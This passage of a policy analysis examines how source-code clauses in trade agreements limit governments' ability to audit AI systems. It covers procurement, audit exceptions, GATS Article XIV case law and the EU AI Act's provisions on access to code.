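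Sanchez-Graells reads these provisions as preserving the role of public buyers as gatekeepers for AI, though he questions whether the negotiators intended this. He thinks a public body that cannot read the code can barely understand the algorithms it is buying. He cites a 2020 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that public bodies sharing software must have the source code and pass it to companies bidding to maintain or develop the software, so that the original developer has no unfair advantage. Sanchez-Graells would apply the same test to AI, so he objects to model contract clauses for buying AI, prepared under the European Commission's auspices, that treat access to source code as optional. If Irion's strict reading of the other exceptions prevails, he expects procurement to become an even more important way for governments to see code before a system goes into use.

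This would help with software that decides visa applications or welfare claims, but not with a bank's credit scoring or Alice's voice assistant, which no public body buys. Jones and colleagues, writing with Sanchez-Graells, identify limits even within the public sector. When a government outsources a service, the contractor may buy the software, and the clause may then apply. In a long supply chain, the algorithm may belong to a company that has no contract with the public body.

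The UK-Ukraine agreement exempts code supplied under a "freely negotiated contract", which may not cover public procurement because public buyers often impose their terms. The EU's agreement with New Zealand avoids this problem by mentioning "a public procurement transaction" separately. Neither text clearly covers a need for the code that arises years after the parties signed the contract.

### Irion's audit exception and the brief's functional test

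Option 2b, Irion's draft exception for audits, would let a government require "auditing or verification of an algorithm expressed in source code" where this contributes to securing compliance with its laws, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The exception covers the activity, whoever requests it, so a legislature could require audits of a whole class of products and choose a regulator, a private firm or a university to carry them out. An audit would only have to contribute to compliance, which is easier to show than necessity.

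A software company would fear the same breadth. A government that wanted code for a local competitor could call its demand an audit, and the safeguards against disclosure would be the only check. Negotiators could reduce the risk by borrowing the requirement of "proportionate and targeted" access from the Singapore agreement's competition exception. Irion's draft also contains a bracketed condition that the laws in question must not be inconsistent with the agreement. The condition is harmless if the audit helps enforce a separate law, such as a ban on sex discrimination. If the only law in question is the one that requires the audit, the condition is circular, because whether that law is consistent depends on whether the exception covers it. Deleting the bracketed words would solve the problem.

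Jones and colleagues suggest an even broader exception, modelled on one for personal data in the EU's agreement with New Zealand, which allows each side the measures "it deems appropriate". With such an exception for AI, governments would not have to renegotiate the exceptions whenever the technology changed. But each government would largely judge its own demands, which the source-code clause is meant to prevent.

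Their more modest proposal is to define conformity assessments by function. The exception would cover any assessment that a regulator or court conducts or commissions, instead of listing the bodies that may demand code. A private laboratory testing credit-scoring software for a regulator would then qualify, whether or not anyone had designated it. The exception would still not cover a trade union examining scheduling software on its own initiative, so Jones and colleagues separately ask for wording that allows audits by workers, consumers and researchers.

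## General exceptions, audit laws and the EU AI Act

If an audit law breaches the source-code clause and none of the built-in exceptions covers it, the government can still invoke the treaty's general exceptions. Most agreements base these on Article XIV of the GATS, the WTO's agreement on trade in services. Panels under the CPTPP and the EU-UK TCA must consider how WTO tribunals have interpreted that article. The government must prove that an exception applies. Irion uses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's image of a doughnut, in which the legislature's remaining freedom is the hole and the treaty's conditions are the ring around it.

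### An audit law under Article XIV

Irion's test case is a law that requires independent audits of AI systems. Such a law might require an outside laboratory to read the code of all credit-scoring software before lenders may use it. Under paragraph (c) of Article XIV, the government has to show that the audit law helps to secure compliance with another law that does not breach the agreement. A ban on sex discrimination in lending would count as such a law, and Irion expects the government to have little trouble at this stage.

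Irion thinks "the haggling would start" over whether outside audits are necessary. A panel weighs the importance of the aim and the law's contribution to it against the restriction on trade. It then asks whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. Irion names two possibilities, internal audits by the company and enforcement after a breach. The government could fairly reply that an internal audit leaves the company to judge itself, and that enforcement depends on somebody noticing the discrimination, which a rejected applicant can rarely do.

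Black-box testing is an alternative that is harder for the government to reject, because the code stays with the company. The government would need evidence that reading the code finds faults that queries miss. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others, which argues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They add that poor audits can make the public trust a system undeservedly. This supports the government's general case, but a panel would ask about credit scoring specifically, where testing the system with a few thousand invented applications might reveal as much as reading the code.

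Irion expects the lack of an agreed international standard for AI audits to weaken the government's case. The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI calls for transparency and accountability but does not mention inspecting or verifying systems. A government that demands more than its trading partners do therefore has no such standard to cite. Irion is also unsure whether a panel would accept that AI's opacity and scale make the risks worse.

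WTO case law makes this less of an obstacle than she suggests. In its 2001 asbestos ruling, the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, held that each member may choose its own level of health protection. In its 2005 ruling on American restrictions on online gambling, it held that the complaining state must name a less restrictive alternative. The defending state must then show why that alternative would not achieve its chosen level of protection or is not reasonably available. An international standard would be useful evidence, but Article XIV does not require one.

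Finally, the government must show that it applies the law without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and not as a disguised trade barrier. These conditions come from the chapeau, the opening words of Article XIV, which Irion calls "an open invitation" to look for inconsistencies. A complaining state might object that most certified testing centres are in the EU, or that the law audits one sector and spares another. The United States lost the gambling case at this stage. The Appellate Body accepted that its restrictions were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States could not show that it also applied them to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A legislature can reduce this risk by accrediting foreign laboratories on equal terms and by not exempting software that domestic banks write for themselves.

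### Narrow laws and newer standards

Irion thinks a law limited to the highest-risk systems has a better chance, because it restricts less trade and addresses a more serious danger. The German Data Ethics Commission's proposal to audit even moderate-risk systems through interfaces would be harder to defend. Andrew Mitchell, Dominic Let and Lingxi Tang take a stricter view in *AI Regulation and the Protection of Source Code* (2023), which Jones and colleagues quote. They advise regulators to require disclosure only in exceptional situations, where a system poses a high risk to public morals, public order, or life or health. They also advise regulators to state the level of protection they want, which makes sense because a panel measures alternatives against that level.

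Irion relies on compliance with other laws, a ground that Mitchell, Let and Tang do not mention in the passage that Jones and colleagues quote. The credit-scoring law is therefore initially easier to defend on her reading than on theirs. Jones and colleagues object to the whole approach. They doubt that severe treaty limits on inspecting AI serve the public interest, even if panels read the exceptions generously.

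International standards bodies have filled part of the gap since 2021. ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI within an organisation in 2023 (ISO/IEC 42001) and one for the firms that certify compliance with it in 2025 (ISO/IEC 42006). These standards make outside checks look more normal, but the certifier examines how a company manages AI, not the code of each product. A complaining state could present such certification as a less restrictive alternative to examining source code. The EU's own technical standards are late. In its 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission acknowledged a lack of harmonised standards for high-risk AI and delays in designating the bodies that assess it.

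Some laws already require audits despite the missing standard. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. A government could cite both as evidence that outside audits are workable. However, the New York auditors compare selection rates between groups, which they can do without source code. Irion's point about the missing standard therefore applies more strongly to laws that require an auditor to read code than to audits in general.

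### How often the general exceptions succeed

Irion writes that governments have found the exceptions very hard to satisfy, citing a 2015 count by the campaign group Public Citizen. The group found that only one of 44 attempts to use Article XIV, or its counterpart for trade in goods, had succeeded. It published the figure to argue that the same exceptions would not work in the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

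The count is a poor guide to whether a government can keep its law. A government that proves necessity but fails on the chapeau loses the case, but it may only need to change how it applies the law. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted the EU's ban on seal products as necessary to protect public morals but faulted its treatment of Inuit hunters. The EU changed that treatment and kept the ban. The United States lost a case in 1998 over its ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles, revised how it applied the ban, and won under the same exception in 2001. The count also leaves out laws that nobody challenged. Still, the EU and the United States spent years in litigation, and a smaller country might drop a bill to avoid that.

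No government appears to have brought a dispute under a source-code clause. Panels under the USMCA, the CPTPP and the EU-UK TCA have dealt with other matters, such as dairy quotas, genetically modified maize and fishing for sandeels. Irion wrote in 2021 that there was no experience with the clause, and there are still no rulings on it.

### The measures on Irion's list

In the vzbv study, Irion listed six measures and proposals that she thought would probably breach the clause. The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme and the Commission's plan for independent testing centres for high-risk AI both concerned outside assessment. Three others concerned interfaces: researchers' access to platform data under the proposed Digital Services Act, the Data Ethics Commission's live interface for regulators, and a plan by Guillaume Klossa, an adviser to a Commission vice-president, for testing media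 platforms' algorithms in sandboxes. The sixth was a French law that treats source code used by the government as a public record.

The cybersecurity scheme has the best prospects because a government can defend it under the security exceptions, which Irion considers easier to satisfy. If a query gives no access to source code, as argued above, the three interface measures need no defence unless they also force a company to hand over code.

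The EU considerably scaled back the plan for testing centres before adopting the AI Act in 2024. Under Article 43, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit-scoring and hiring software, check their own compliance. An outside body assesses some biometric systems, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment. For most systems, the EU thus chose one of the alternatives that Irion feared a panel would prefer. When it proposed the Act, the Commission justified this choice on grounds other than trade law, saying that AI was developing fast and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to accumulate.

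Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, through interfaces where appropriate. A platform may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Irion wrote in 2022 that it was "by no means certain" that the general exceptions would justify this access, and no government has yet put the question to a panel. Most of the platforms are American or Chinese, and the EU has no agreement containing a source-code clause with either country, which means few of them have a home government that could complain. A source-code clause at the WTO could have allowed more home governments to do so.

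### The trade department's changes to the AI Act

In the 2023 Euractiv article *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported on internal Commission documents that Irion had obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents probably came from her June 2022 request to the Commission's trade department for legal assessments of the clause's compatibility with EU law. That request, published as *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (2022), was partly successful.

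Most Favoured Nation quotes the article at length. On 9 April 2021, twelve days before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the trade department wrote to the digital policy department. It thanked the department for earlier changes to the rules on technical documentation and asked for more, to bring the draft into line with the EU-UK TCA. The draft gave market surveillance authorities (national regulators that check products on sale) and notified bodies (independent auditors that assess products before sale) "full" access to source code. The trade department wanted "full" deleted in both places. It also wanted the text to specify that notified bodies could access the code only to assess whether a high-risk system complied, and to bind both groups to confidentiality. According to Bertuzzi, the published proposal contained all these changes.

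Parliament and the member states then changed the rules again.

| Who gets access | Commission's 2021 proposal | Adopted AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | Source code, where necessary to assess compliance and on a reasoned request | Source code, on the same conditions, but only after tests and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
| Notified bodies | Source code, where necessary to assess compliance and on a reasoned request | The training and trained models, including parameters, after all other reasonable means have failed |
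| The Commission, for general-purpose AI models | No provision | Access through APIs or other technical means, including source code |

The new condition for market surveillance authorities fits the necessity test well, because a regulator that has tried everything else can easily explain why it needs the code. Notified bodies lost their express right to source code but gained access to the model's parameters. These are often more informative than the code and, as argued earlier, probably fall outside the source-code clause.

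Draft enforcement rules from March 2026 would let the Commission inspect the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure of general-purpose models, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (2026). Companies would have at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings. If a British company owned the code, the Commission could try to rely on Article 207's exception for the safety of users online, which fits a public chatbot better than most high-risk software.

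The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulators therefore have little experience of demanding source code under the Act.

EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* argues that the clause in the Singapore agreement directly affects enforcement of the AI Act, because trade-law proportionality tests still govern its exceptions. That seems too pessimistic about the access listed in the table, since the agreement expressly preserves the ability of regulators and conformity assessment bodies to demand it.

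### What the documents prove

The note is good evidence that the clause influenced the 2021 proposal. Trade officials cited a specific agreement and asked for specific wording, and their colleagues made the changes within two weeks. Most Favoured Nation, which is far more sympathetic to trade rules than Irion, treats the episode as proof that digital trade rules have an effect. The episode also supports Irion's view that the clause can shape a law without anyone bringing a dispute.

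Jones and colleagues, citing Bertuzzi's article, make the stronger claim that the EU "had to reduce the scope of its regulatory ambitions". The reported changes do not show this, because both groups of inspectors could still demand the code, and limits of necessity and confidentiality are common in EU law anyway. The treaty also did not clearly require the EU to delete "full", because an authority that needs all of the code to assess a product could defend a demand for all of it.

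The later restrictions are even harder to attribute to trade law, because software companies had their own reasons for wanting to limit access to source code. Newman (2024), in *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access*, reports that the software lobby BSA was worried about trade secrets and intellectual property. *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), by the European technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, still called for removing the Act's provisions on source-code access.

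Irion's study may have prompted the note. She had presented the study to the Commission about ten weeks earlier, but neither Bertuzzi's account nor any published document shows a connection.

In April 2023 a person representing an unnamed non-governmental organisation asked the European Commission for its trade department's documents on the AI Act. The Commission identified 14, withheld two entirely and redacted parts of two others. It said disclosure could harm international relations and argued that negotiating partners at the WTO and in bilateral talks could use the information, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* (2024). In September 2024, during the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission released more because time had passed and some negotiations had ended. The Ombudsman closed the case as settled and found no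 manifest error in the remaining redactions.

The decision does not mention source code, so it cannot confirm Bertuzzi's account. But it shows that the Commission saw a link between the AI Act and its trade negotiations and kept part of its reasoning secret while Parliament was debating the Act. Irion had already complained in 2021 that the Commission consults the public and publishes impact assessments when it drafts EU laws, but does not explain how it checks that a trade agreement is compatible with those laws.

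### A carve-out modelled on personal data

Jones and colleagues advise the UK to rewrite its commitments, for example during the upcoming CPTPP review, rather than rely on the general exceptions. Their broadest proposal is the exception for AI modelled on the personal-data article in the EU's agreement with New Zealand. Under that article, nothing in the entire agreement affects the protection provided by each side's data measures.

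If a similar carve-out covered AI, the government defending the credit-scoring law would no longer have to explain why an internal audit or a black-box test would not be enough, and the chapeau would not apply. A panel might still require good faith, as a WTO panel did in 2019 when Russia relied on the security exception, which also leaves much to the judgment of the state invoking it.

The EU can insist on such wording for personal data because its law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Governments that want to protect their software exports have less reason to accept it for AI, since it would allow most of what the source-code clause forbids. A narrower carve-out could drop the necessity test but keep the ban on arbitrary discrimination. A legislature could then choose outside audits over internal ones, and a trading partner could still challenge a law that required outside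 audits only for foreign software.
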